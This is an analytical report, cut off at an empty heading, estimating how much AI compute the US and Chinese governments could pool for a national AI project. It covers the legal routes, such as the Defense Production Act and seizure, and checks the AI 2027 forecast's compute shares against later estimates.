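The chips are of different types, which makes it hard to use them all in one training run. Chips in a run must wait for each other's results, so slow chips hold up fast ones unless engineers give them less work. Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips also each need their own software. If Nvidia chips make up 60% of the American total, as they do of the world's, a project using only those would have 18 million H100e for the run, enough for 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP. The other chips could still run experiments, generate training data or serve users.

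The distance between data centers is a harder problem. Colossus 2 could perform about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, less than a twentieth of the headline figure. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, no site will hold 27 million H100e until early 2029. Before then, a run on that scale would have to combine many sites.

Suppose two sites train a model with 10 trillion parameters and exchange two bytes per parameter after each step. Each site must send 20 terabytes, which takes 16 seconds over a link that carries 10 terabits a second. If each step takes a minute of computing, the exchange adds about a quarter to the time, unless the chips can keep working while the data travels. The sites can also exchange results less often, but the model may then learn less from the same amount of computing. Developers will probably have to solve this problem even without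 a national project, since IFP expects the largest clusters of 2030 to span several data centres, possibly in different regions.

Serving users also takes up much of the compute, and research takes a large part of the rest. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its models. A government project would need experiments too. Berg and Ho note that developers must test their methods at intermediate sizes before a very large run, and that these tests take time however many chips are available.

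Dean expected a leading developer in 2027 to use about 20% of its compute for training runs and 35% for experiments. If a project gave 20% of 30 million H100e to a single training run, that run would reach about 4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. That is 80 times the compute used to train Grok 4, but a fifth of what Berg and Ho projected.

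## How far each government could direct private compute

Private companies own almost all of the 30 million H100e likely to be running in the United States at the end of 2026. A national project would control only the chips whose work it could decide, by paying or compelling their owners. Published estimates mostly assume that the project could direct private chips. Berg and Ho, for example, assume ample political support and pool the private compute without asking how the government would get it. China's government has more influence over its companies, but there is even less evidence about how much of their compute it could direct.

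### Contracts and partnerships

The US government can rent computing capacity like any other customer, without special legal power, and could have it within weeks if a cloud company has chips free. Its contracts with AI developers have been small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic $200 million to build prototypes, DW reports. OpenAI's cloud spending that year implies that renting one H100e for a year cost about $10,000, so the whole award would have paid for about 20,000 H100e for a year, or 1% of what OpenAI used. Most such contracts are also for the use of a model, which gives the government no say over the chips.

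A project could sign much larger contracts. A tenth of the AI compute running in the United States, or 3 million H100e, would cost about $30 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 price. But Google agreed to pay SpaceX about four times as much per H100e from October 2026, which would raise the bill to nearly $120 billion. The government could afford either sum, since the administration requested about $1.45 trillion for defence in fiscal year 2027. Finding the chips would be harder, because other customers have reserved much of the capacity for years ahead.

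The administration has also requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Spending all of it in 2027 would buy about 1.3 million H100e at Berg and Ho's prices or 3 million at Dean's. That is several times the capacity of the Department of Energy's five machines, but only 1 to 3% of the compute likely to be in the United States by the end of that year. Congress may never approve the money. The request is part of a $350 billion package that Republicans planned to pass without Democratic votes, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Democrats are about to take control of both chambers.

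In a partnership, developers would bring compute they already have. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* proposes that the Army help build and guard data centres and power plants while companies keep developing the AI. The precedent is the original Manhattan Project, for which the Army built the towns and plants at Oak Ridge, Hanford and Los Alamos in under two years. Companies would still operate the chips, so the project would control only what each agreement gave it.

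Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer an open, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. They argue that a secret, centralised project would lose public trust, and that a race to build huge data centres and power plants would favour China, which excels at large construction. Much of their programme's spending would go on education, energy and safety research, so it could be very expensive and still have a low consolidation fraction.

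Developers have shown they will work with the military without being forced. By February 2026, Anthropic was the only one of its peers not supplying a new internal military network, according to AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). But supplying a model is a much smaller commitment than handing over the chips a company needs to train its next one.

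### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two kinds of power in Title I of the Act. The first is the priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers for something a company already sells. Agencies routinely use these orders, including for software and IT services. The Manhattan Project obtained scarce supplies with a similar priority rating, AAA, before the Act existed.

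The other kind goes much further, because the president can require a company to accept a contract, and he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. Computing time is a service and a data centre is a facility, so the wording appears to cover both. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Presidents have otherwise hardly used it since the 1950s, and courts have never settled how far it extends.

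According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A president could probably justify both findings for AI chips, because chip factories are selling everything they can make and rental prices are rising.

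A priority order would be easier to defend in court if the company already sells what the government wants. By default, the regulations let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply or services they do not perform. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave already rent out AI chips, so an order for that capacity would be for a service they perform. Meta has built most of its computing capacity for its own use and could reply that it does not offer the service. Google could say the same about the chips that run its search engine. To get those chips, the government would probably need to use its allocation power or have the Commerce Department override the default rule.

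A priority order could take effect within days if the chips are free or the company can move other customers off them. An allocation covering millions of chips would take longer, because officials would first need to know which company has which chips, where they are and what they are being used for. Officials could use the Act's information-gathering powers, in Title VII, to help find this out. The Biden administration used those powers to make developers report on their training runs, under an executive order that has since been rescinded.

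The Act no longer lets the government requisition property. Congress let that part of the Act expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, although Berg and Ho write that the government could use the Act to requisition resources and the means of generating energy. A project could try to allocate a power station's output under Title I, but it could not use the Act to take over the station.

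### Will the Act still be in force?

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and Congress has recently renewed them for only months at a time. They lapsed in October and November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains that the annual defence law then moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026. Congress moved it again, to 11 December 2026, in a stopgap budget law that President Trump signed on 2 September, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

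Another short extension of the Act is likely but not certain. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reported on 3 December that the White House budget office was preparing for a stopgap budget lasting until 31 March 2027. The previous stopgap extended the Act, so the next one could too.

During a lapse in the Defense Production Act, agencies cannot sign new contracts with a priority rating or add a rating to an existing one. They can arguably still place orders under rated contracts signed earlier, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*. A project that began during a lapse could therefore make little use of the Act unless the government already had suitable contracts with cloud companies.

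A longer renewal could come with tighter limits. A bill that a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026 would extend the Act to September 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. It would also stop him from controlling the general civilian distribution of any material for more than a year, with one possible 180-day extension (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A 100-day training run would fit within that limit, but a project lasting several years would not. The bill had no Senate counterpart by August.

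The Defense Production Act is in regular use. In October 2026 Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Companies rarely resist subsidies like this one. An executive order of March 2026, described in Covington's *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), clarified how the president delegates his powers under the Act to other officials.

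### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms. Officials said that otherwise the government could declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Act to obtain the software without the company's consent, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026).

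Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer depends on whether the Pentagon was demanding an existing product or a new one. The government could argue that Claude without contractual restrictions is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. An order to retrain Claude without its built-in limits would look much more like a demand for something new, and might also violate Anthropic's freedom of speech. He thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favours the government in the dispute over contractual terms, but that neither side is certain to win.

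An order for compute would avoid some of these problems. Rented chips work the same way for a government project as for any other tenant, so the cloud company would not have to make anything new or build a model that expresses views it rejects. In that respect, the legal case for taking over rented capacity is stronger than the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. But a project would displace thousands of customers from millions of chips, whereas the Pentagon wanted to change the terms for one customer. Courts are sceptical when officials use unclear wording to claim vast economic powers, and the Supreme Court had recently used that reasoning to strike down most of Trump's emergency tariffs.

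How much compute a government could direct would also depend on which company it gave orders to. Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so an order to Anthropic could at most redirect the capacity it leases. To take more, the government would have to give orders to Amazon, Google and the other owners.

Using the Act this way would quickly meet legal and political resistance. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the threatened step unprecedented and warned of a massive legal fight. Because the Act has criminal penalties, a company would probably obey under protest and ask a court for a temporary order blocking the demand. Rozenshtein says a judge can sometimes grant such an order within days. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy support for it in both parties, according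 to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

However, the government may not need to win in court. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observes that having a power available can be enough to get a result through consultation. A company that expects to lose some of its chips might voluntarily offer a smaller share, especially if its competitors have already done so. The threat of an order could therefore add more compute to a project than an actual order.

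### Forced sale, merger and seizure

No general law lets a president order two American companies to merge or make one sell its data centres to the state, so Congress would have to pass one. In April 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or stop operating it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. That case depended on ByteDance being Chinese, so it would not help the government against Google or Microsoft. The process was also slow, and ByteDance still had not sold a year after the law passed.

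A merger of developers would bring in less hardware than the developers use. OpenAI and Anthropic together used the equivalent of about 27% of the AI compute running in the United States at the end of 2025, but they leased it. The merged company would still owe rent, and the owners could still refuse to extend the leases. A forced sale of Google or Meta would transfer ownership of the chips, along with businesses worth far more.

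Seizure is the most forceful route. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, but the president generally needs a law that authorises him to do so. Two historical cases show how much difference such a law makes:

- **Railways, 1917.** Congress had passed a law in 1916 that let the president take over transport in wartime. President Wilson announced on 26 December 1917 that he would take over the railways, and the order took effect two days later. The government ran competing lines as one system until March 1920 and compensated the owners on the basis of their earlier income.
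- **Steel mills, 1952.** President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, without relying on any law. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later.

The railway case is the closest precedent for pooling compute, because the government combined the operations of rival companies without buying them. With a similar law, a project could take control of data centres within days, though their staff would have to cooperate.

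Compensating owners for half of the compute running in the United States at the end of 2026 would cost about $500 billion, or two years of an Apollo-scale budget, at the lowest price in Berg and Ho's calculation (about $33,000 per H100e, including buildings). Taking the chips temporarily and paying rent would cost $150 billion a year at OpenAI's 2025 price and several times that at the price Google agreed with SpaceX. Courts often decide the amount after the government has taken the property, so the cost need not delay the project.

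### What would resist pooling

Almost every chip in service already has a user. Some users have multi-year contracts, and a cloud company that broke them could face large claims. Section 707 of the Act protects a company from such claims when it obeys an order under the Act, and Haynes Boone notes that this protection continues even if the rest of the Act lapses. The customers would still lose the capacity, and many are smaller AI developers that could not get it elsewhere.

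Some of the work that private AI compute does would be hard to stop. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 ran models for users, and businesses rely on such models for programming, customer service and research. Most hospital records, bank accounts and government websites are hosted on ordinary servers, which a project would not need, but companies have built AI models into many of the same services. Officials would have to work out which of these uses of AI the country could do without.

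The companies also use revenue from today's chips to pay for next year's. Suppose one project pools 60% of a country's compute, but the loss of revenue slows growth in that country's stock to 1.5-fold a year. Another takes only 30% and leaves growth at 2.5-fold. The smaller project catches up when:

0.6 × 1.5^t = 0.3 × 2.5^t

This gives t = ln 2 / ln (2.5 / 1.5), or about 1.4 years. A short project has reason to take as much compute as it can, while a longer one may end up with more if it lets most commercial work continue. Government money could replace the lost commercial revenue, but private spending on data centres is now well above an Apollo-scale budget.

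### American chips abroad

American companies own a large amount of AI compute in other countries. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers owned about 14.2 million H100e worldwide, while the United States hosted about 13.6 million H100e across all owners. CoreWeave, xAI and Tesla owned about 1.5 million. If all of their chips were in the United States, the hyperscalers could have had at most 12.1 million there and at least 2.1 million abroad. This estimate is very uncertain because the ownership and location figures come from different methods.

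Washington has power over the companies that own these chips but not over the countries that host them. A company can run a data centre in Ireland largely from the United States, so an American order to its head office could take effect immediately. But the host government could forbid the company to obey or close the site. The Defense Production Act mainly covers domestic industry, so an order for capacity in another country would have a weaker legal basis. The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American companies to hand over data they store abroad, but it does not cover computing capacity.

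An ally might agree to let the project use chips in its territory, perhaps in return for a share of the results. Without such an agreement, a cautious estimate should leave out compute abroad.

### Three fractions for the United States

The fractions below are illustrative calculations from the figures above, not published estimates. They apply to compute running in the United States and assume the government has decided to start a project. The five leading developers used at most 56% of that compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI alone used up to 16%. Federal machines add about 1%.

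| Case | What the project controls | Calculation | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One leading developer's research compute and the federal machines | 16% / 2 + 1% = 9% | 10% |
| Middle | The research compute of all five developers and the federal machines | 56% / 2 + 1% = 29% | 30% |
| High | Four-fifths of the five developers' compute and half of everything else | 0.8 × 56% + 0.5 × 44% = 67% | 65% |

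In the low case, the government partners with a single company, which devotes half of its chips to the project and keeps serving customers with the other half. The government could arrange this by contract in a few months. OpenAI's share of American compute has probably grown during 2026, so the result is rounded up.

The middle case requires all five developers to cooperate, whether out of patriotism, for money or because the government has threatened to use the Act. They could redirect research chips within weeks of an agreement, since they already decide what those chips do. The main weakness is the division by two, because only OpenAI's split between research and serving users is known with any confidence, and the other four may differ. Some of the developers' chips are also abroad, which would lower the fraction, while their growing share of the world's compute would raise it.

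In the high case, the project also takes compute from cloud customers, advertising and search. This would require a new law from Congress, or an allocation order that was broader than any since the Korean War and survived in court. Congress could pass a law quickly in a war or another severe emergency, but in ordinary times it could take a year or more. The two proportions in this case are guesses about how much work the country could stop. Even 65% is near the bottom of the range needed for the four- to fivefold gain that Berg and Ho claim from pooling.

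### China's means of control

People often assume that Beijing could quickly unify most of China's compute if it chose to. One argument for this is that China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 allows the state to requisition civilian property, with compensation, once it has declared a mobilisation. Chinese companies are also much less likely than American ones to persuade a court to block a government order, so a lawsuit of the kind Anthropic could bring against the Pentagon would not be a serious obstacle in China.

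The government has also shown that it can decide which chips companies buy. In early 2026 it held up imports of H200s ordered by Chinese companies, which accepted the decision even though it was costly for them. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) describes similar pressure on data centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for large sites that use Chinese chips. Newer guidelines require any data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips, even if that means replacing foreign chips in a project under construction.

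These rules show that Beijing can stop purchases and influence which chips go into new data centers. Telling companies what to run on chips they already have would go further, and there is no public example of Beijing doing this on the scale of a national project. The chip rules also make it harder to gather as much compute as possible, because a site that replaces Nvidia chips with slower Chinese ones loses capacity. But they make the remaining chips easier for the state to keep running if foreign suppliers withdraw support.

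The state is directly involved in many new sites. Tao reports that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres, led by large technology companies and state-owned enterprises. The central government has encouraged local governments to build somewhat ahead of demand, and they offer subsidies for this. Where a state-owned company runs a site, the government could probably redirect the chips there within days by official order.

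Beijing also wants to connect these places into a national computing network. Under the "East Data, West Compute" programme, which began in 2022, cities in the west build data centres to handle work from the east, where land and electricity cost more. If all the sites used the same system for assigning jobs, officials could see which chips were free and send work to them. That would help a project run many separate experiments or serve many users, but it would help much less with a single large training run.

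### Idle and scattered capacity

Building ahead of demand leaves spare capacity, which could make pooling compute cheaper in China than in the United States, because a project that took idle chips would displace no paying customers. If Nick Corvino of ChinaTalk is right that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, the state could in principle take over most of the country's compute with little economic damage.

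That conclusion relies too heavily on a rough assumption. The other 80% includes chips waiting briefly for the next request, and a company cannot give those up without slowing its service. Data centres around Huawei's Horinger campus reportedly have about 76% of their racks in use, which suggests much less spare room at good sites. Chips stand idle for years mainly because they are slow, badly connected or hard to program, and those problems would remain if the state took control. Tao notes that many of the western sites in the national programme still focus on ordinary computing and storage.

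Official figures for China's capacity need similar care. Tao reports that China had 788 exaFLOP/s of AI compute in June 2025, measured in 16-bit format. One exaFLOP/s is 10^18 operations per second, and an H100 performs about 9.9 × 10^14 in the same format:

(788 × 10^18) / (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 796,000 H100e

IDC, a market research company, expected the total to reach 1,037 exaFLOP/s by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100e. The official figure may include chips too weak for frontier work. Ten thousand chips with a tenth of an H100's speed count as 1,000 H100e but are of little use for training a leading model. Even so, the projection is only about half of the 2 million H100e that outside researchers think were in China at the time.

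Smuggled chips could explain much of the difference, because their owners have reason not to report them. The official count may also miss chips in private companies' own buildings. In either case, the government may lack a full list of the compute it would need to unify. It could order companies to provide one, but owners who feared losing their chips would have reason to underreport them.

The chips are also spread across many sites. Two other sites may be as large as Horinger, and if they are, the three together hold about 240,000 H100e. To reach a million, or half of China's compute, the project would need another 760,000. The state would have to take over 76 more sites to get them if each held 10,000 H100e. Many of the chips belong to competing companies, including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, each with its own software and customers. Chinese demand for AI services is growing quickly,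 so these companies would lose business if the state took their chips.

Mixed hardware is another obstacle, as it would be in the United States. Huawei's chips make up a little over 40% of the compute in China, and most of the rest comes from several generations of Nvidia chips.

Offshore compute is the part of their supply that Chinese developers could most easily lose. The US government could order American owners to cut off access once it learned that a Chinese national project was using it, so the fractions for China exclude this compute.

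### Three fractions for China

The fractions for China are also illustrative, and they depend more on judgement than the American ones because no list of owners covers the country's compute. Separating the chips by origin at least makes those judgements easier to see. Chinese-made chips are the easiest for the state to direct, since many are at sites it supports. Large private companies bought most of the legally imported chips, and smuggled chips are spread among buyers who may be hard to find.

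| Origin | Compute in China (H100e) | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese designers | 904,000 | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Smuggled | 660,000 | 0% | 25% | 60% |
| All chips in China | 2,024,000 | 22% | 51% | 80% |
| Fraction, rounded | | 20% | 50% | 80% |

In the low case, the project uses state-backed sites and takes no chips from the large technology companies. The government could probably assemble this compute within a few months. In the middle case, those companies also contribute half of their legally imported chips and keep the rest for their customers. The high case is a full mobilisation in which the state takes nearly every chip it can find. This would take longer, because officials would have to locate chips at hundreds of sites and keep them working after their owners lost control.

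China could plausibly unify most of its compute, but the evidence that it could do so quickly is weak. It could quickly set up a project using 20% of its compute, and the state has the legal power to direct close to 80%, but nothing suggests that Beijing could reach the higher figure in weeks.

These fractions depend on the mix of chips. If Huawei makes 880,000 H100e in 2026 and China receives no H200s, Chinese-designed chips will make up about 52% of China's year-end stock of 3.4 million H100e, and the low case will rise to 26%. If private companies receive a million H200s, the Chinese-designed share will be about 41% and the low case will stay near 20%, although China will have more compute in total.

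## The AI 2027 forecast of compute shares, checked against later estimates

The most explicit public model of who would hold the world's AI compute is the forecast Dean wrote in April 2025 for AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. He estimated how many chips the world's factories could make, divided them among owners, and then divided the owners' capacity among users. He gives a single Chinese AGI project 12% of the world's compute at the end of 2027, compared with 20% for the leading American company. These two shares are much closer than the two countries' national totals.

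### From factories to owners

Dean splits growth in the world's compute into better chips and more chips. For better chips, he uses Epoch AI's historical trend, in which computing speed per unit of chip area grows 1.35-fold a year. He checks this trend against Nvidia's plans for its 2027 Rubin chips, which he expected to be six times as fast as an H100 and 2.4 times as large. Their speed per unit of area would then be 2.5 times the H100's, which is about what three years of 1.35-fold growth would produce.

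For the number of chips, he looks for the step in manufacturing that limits the rest. Silicon wafers were not the limit, because AI chips used at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023. The limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Dean expected capacity for both to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. He rounded the result to 1.65, and combining the two rates gives:

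1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.25 times as much compute each year

In the AI 2027 forecast, the world's stock of AI compute rises from 8.5 million H100 equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2024 to 18 million in 2025, 40 million in 2026 and 100 million in December 2027. The last increase is 2.5-fold, partly because AI systems were expected to help design chips by then. At the normal rate of 2.25-fold, the stock would reach 90 million.

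Dean estimated the owners' 2025 purchases from their announced budgets. Microsoft, for example, planned to spend $80 billion on AI. He assumed that 70% of this, or $56 billion, would go on AI servers, enough for 2.4 million H100e at $23,000 each. The shares for 2027 depend more on his judgement of which companies would expand fastest. He gave 18% of the world's compute each to Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and 9% each to Meta, xAI and the remaining American owners combined. China's four largest technology companies together got 8%, the leading AI developer 6%, and owners in all other countries 5%.

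### From owners to users

In the forecast, OpenAI represents whichever company leads, and it rents most of its compute. Google and Meta keep their chips but shift them to AGI work. Dean assumed that each used about 30% of its AI compute for this work at the end of 2024, and that the share would rise to 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by the end of 2027.

| User | Share of world compute, end of 2024 | Share, December 2027 |
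|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Google's AGI work | 6% | 16% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| Meta's AGI work | 4% | 6% |
| China's AGI work | 2% or 3% | 12% |
| Other users in the US | 23% | 11% |
| Other users in the rest of the world | 18% | 11% |

The 12% user share for xAI is probably a slip. Dean says xAI uses exactly the compute it owns, but he gives it only 9% as an owner. Once the non-AGI work of Google, Meta and China is included, the user shares add up to 103 or 104%, and lowering xAI's to 9% brings the total close to 100%.

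With the published shares, OpenAI has 1.7 times as much compute as China's AGI project. The five American developers together have 65% of the world's compute, or 5.4 times as much as China's project. If xAI has 9%, that ratio falls to 5.2.

### How much depends on the 90%

In the forecast, China's share of the world's AI compute falls only slightly, from 14% at the end of 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027. The fraction of China's compute used for AGI rises to 90%, or about 12% of the world's compute. Dean gives no calculation for the 90%, which is higher than even a full mobilisation would plausibly achieve, based on the illustrative fractions for China given earlier.

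He also gives two starting values for the fraction of China's compute used for AGI. His estimate for late 2024 is 20%, which is 3% of the world's compute. His projection for 2027 compares the 90% with an earlier 40%, which he equates to 2% of the world's compute. This is inconsistent, because 40% of China's compute would be more than 5% of the world's. He more likely meant 20%, which implies that he expected the fraction to rise 4.5-fold in three years.

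The table keeps everything else in the forecast fixed and changes only this fraction.

| Part of China's compute that works on AGI | Share of world compute | OpenAI's lead | Lead of all five US developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6% | 7.7 to 1 | 25 to 1 |
| 40% | 5.2% | 3.8 to 1 | 12.5 to 1 |
| 90% | 12% | 1.7 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 |

This assumption affects the ratio more than any other in the forecast. If China's total share were 8% instead of 13%, for example, OpenAI's lead would grow only from 1.7 times to 2.8 times.

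Dean's starting share for China also includes compute that Chinese firms use abroad. If the 13% for 2027 includes it too, a Chinese national project could not count on 90% of that share, because the US government could cut off the compute rented abroad.

### The same shares in the scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two countries might reach the shares in Dean's forecast, using two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China's leader begins to nationalise AI research, and the main Chinese developers gradually join a group led by DeepCent. China then has 12% of the world's AI compute, and the group uses almost half of that compute. More than 80% of new chips go to a "Centralized Development Zone" beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. *Footnotes* (Kokotajlo and Lifland) explains that the other half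 of China's compute runs services such as recommendation algorithms, and that much of it is in small, scattered clusters.

AI 2027 forecasts that China's Centralized Development Zone will hold 40% of the country's compute, or 2 million H100e, by February 2027. For August, it forecasts that China will have 10% of the world's compute, OpenBrain 20%, and all American companies together 70%. In the main text, DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute by then. The footnotes give a lower figure, with 60% in the zone and 15% at other sites that DeepCent uses. If DeepCent has that 75%, it has 7.5% of the world's compute, and OpenBrain's lead over it is 2.7 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

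The US government pools compute in only one of the scenario's two endings. In November 2027 the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's 10%. Another 20% is American but stays outside the project, because it is in small clusters, does critical work or would be too hard to secure.

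The merged project controls 50 of America's 70 percentage points of world AI compute, a consolidation fraction of 71%, slightly above the 65% in the illustrative high case for the United States. AI 2027 makes this possible by assuming that the companies' leaders cooperate. They bring no lawsuits, accept token payments for their compute and get a role in running the merged company. According to the footnotes, the plan would be a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the leaders resisted.

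*Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's later reply to readers who thought its AI 2027 scenario had underrated China, gives another version of the forecast. In this version, China has 15% of the world's compute and pools two-thirds of it, or 10% of the world total. The leading American company has 15 to 20%.

| Version | China's total share | Part pooled | Chinese project's share | Largest US project's share | US lead |
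|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, December 2027 | 13% | 90% | 12% | 20% | 1.7 to 1 |
| *AI 2027* main text, August 2027 | 10% | Almost all | About 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| *AI 2027* footnotes, August 2027 | 10% | 75% | 7.5% | 20% | 2.7 to 1 |
| *AI 2027*, after the US merger | 10% | Almost all | About 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 |
| *Why America Wins*, 2026–27 | 15% | 67% | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2 to 1 |

China's total share of AI compute and the fraction of it pooled in the project both vary considerably between versions, but mostly in opposite directions, so the project's share stays near 10%. AI Futures Project's *Summary* of the scenario lists that 10% as the zone's alone, but the footnotes' figures put the zone at only 6%.

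All these ratios are based on the chips' rated speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that China's chips are slower on average and come in many types, which makes them harder to use together. In the story, DeepCent overcomes most of this difficulty within about a month, using an AI model that China stole from OpenBrain. Without that model, the American lead in usable compute would be larger than the table shows.

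### Forecast and outcome

Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate that about 20 million had been sold by then. He was further off on new chips, expecting factories to add 11 million H100e during the year, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 13 million. The totals are closer because Dean also counted about 2 million H100e from before 2023, most of which Epoch AI leaves out.

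The AI 2027 forecast put the leading company's share at 9% for the period from July 2025 to February 2026. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 were 8.7% of all the compute sold and 10.9% of what was running. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* put the leader's share at 10 to 15%. The top of that range is probably too high, because even the upper end of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI, 2.185 million H100e, is less than 14% of running compute.

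Dean's largest error for a single American company was on xAI. He expected it to buy 1.3 million H100e in 2025, which would have brought its total to 1.5 million, but it owned about 550,000 at the end of the year. By mid-2026 its two large sites had 1.4 million, but it had begun renting some of them to Anthropic. Its own developers then had about 3% of the world's compute, so a 12% share at the end of 2027 looks very unlikely.

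The accuracy of the forecasts for China depends on whether they count the chips China uses or the chips located there. Dean put the share China uses at 13 to 14%, which was about right, since the later estimate is about 14%. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the share located in China at 12%, which was too high, since the later estimate is about 10%.

AI 2027 overestimated China's share of the world's AI compute more than its number of chips, because other countries added more chips than it expected. It forecast that China would have 3 million H100e in mid-2026, twice as many as a year earlier. Later estimates put China's stock at about 2 million at the end of 2025 and 3.4 to 4.4 million at the end of 2026, so it probably had between 2.6 and 3 million in mid-2026. Three million would be 12% of a world stock of 25 million, but the world had about 32 million by then.

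The footnotes also divide the 1.5 million H100e that China gains over that year by source, and some of the totals are close to Epoch AI's estimates even though the assumptions behind them look wrong. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected 2 million of Huawei's 910C chips, worth 800,000 H100e. Epoch AI expects a similar 880,000 H100e from Huawei in 2026, but from 1.5 million chips of several models, averaging about 0.6 H100e each. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed 0.4 for the 910C, about half of Epoch AI's value for that chip. They also expected smugglers to bring in 60,000 GB300s, worth 450,000 H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's rate of about 480,000 for 2025. They must have counted each GB300 as 7.5 H100e, three times its usual value. The remaining 250,000 H100e were legal imports.

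| Quantity | AI 2027 forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | About 20 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million H100e | Near 50 million if recent growth holds |
| Leading company's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 8.7% of sold compute, 10.9% of running compute |
| Leading company's share, end of 2026 | 14% | About 14% of sold compute if OpenAI quadruples in 2026 |
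| xAI's compute, end of 2025 | 1.5 million H100e | About 550,000 owned |
| China's share by use, end of 2025 | 13–14% | About 14% |
| China's share by location, end of 2025 | About 12% | About 10% |
| China's share by location, end of 2026 | 10–12% | 7–9% |

Growth in 2026 has been faster than Dean forecast. At recent rates, the world's stock passed 40 million H100e around the start of October, three months early, and will reach 100 million about three months early too. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, but worldwide capital spending on AI is now close to $1 trillion a year.

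The leading American developers are also on course to match the forecast. Epoch AI reports outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5 to 6 GW of capacity at the end of 2026. OpenAI expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and Dean forecast 10 GW for the leader in December 2027. Anthropic is the main surprise, because Dean expected it to have about half as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2027, but it may already have about as much power as OpenAI.

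*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own forecast, found compute growth "mostly on pace", except possibly for the largest training run. The group estimated, though it was very unsure, that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Dean had expected a run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP to finish by February 2026, about eight times the size of the largest run now known. A company can evidently gain compute at the forecast rate without using much more of it for any single run.

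None of this tests the 90% figure. In the scenario, the first step towards it comes in mid-2026, when almost half of China's compute joins one group. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent still compete with each other. There is also no known site like the scenario's zone at Tianwan. In February 2027, the fictional zone has about 20 times as much compute as Huawei's Horinger campus is expected to have in December 2026. Beijing could be pooling compute in secret, but a site with 2 million H100 equivalents would be hard to hide from satellites.

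### Did the forecast neglect Chinese chips?

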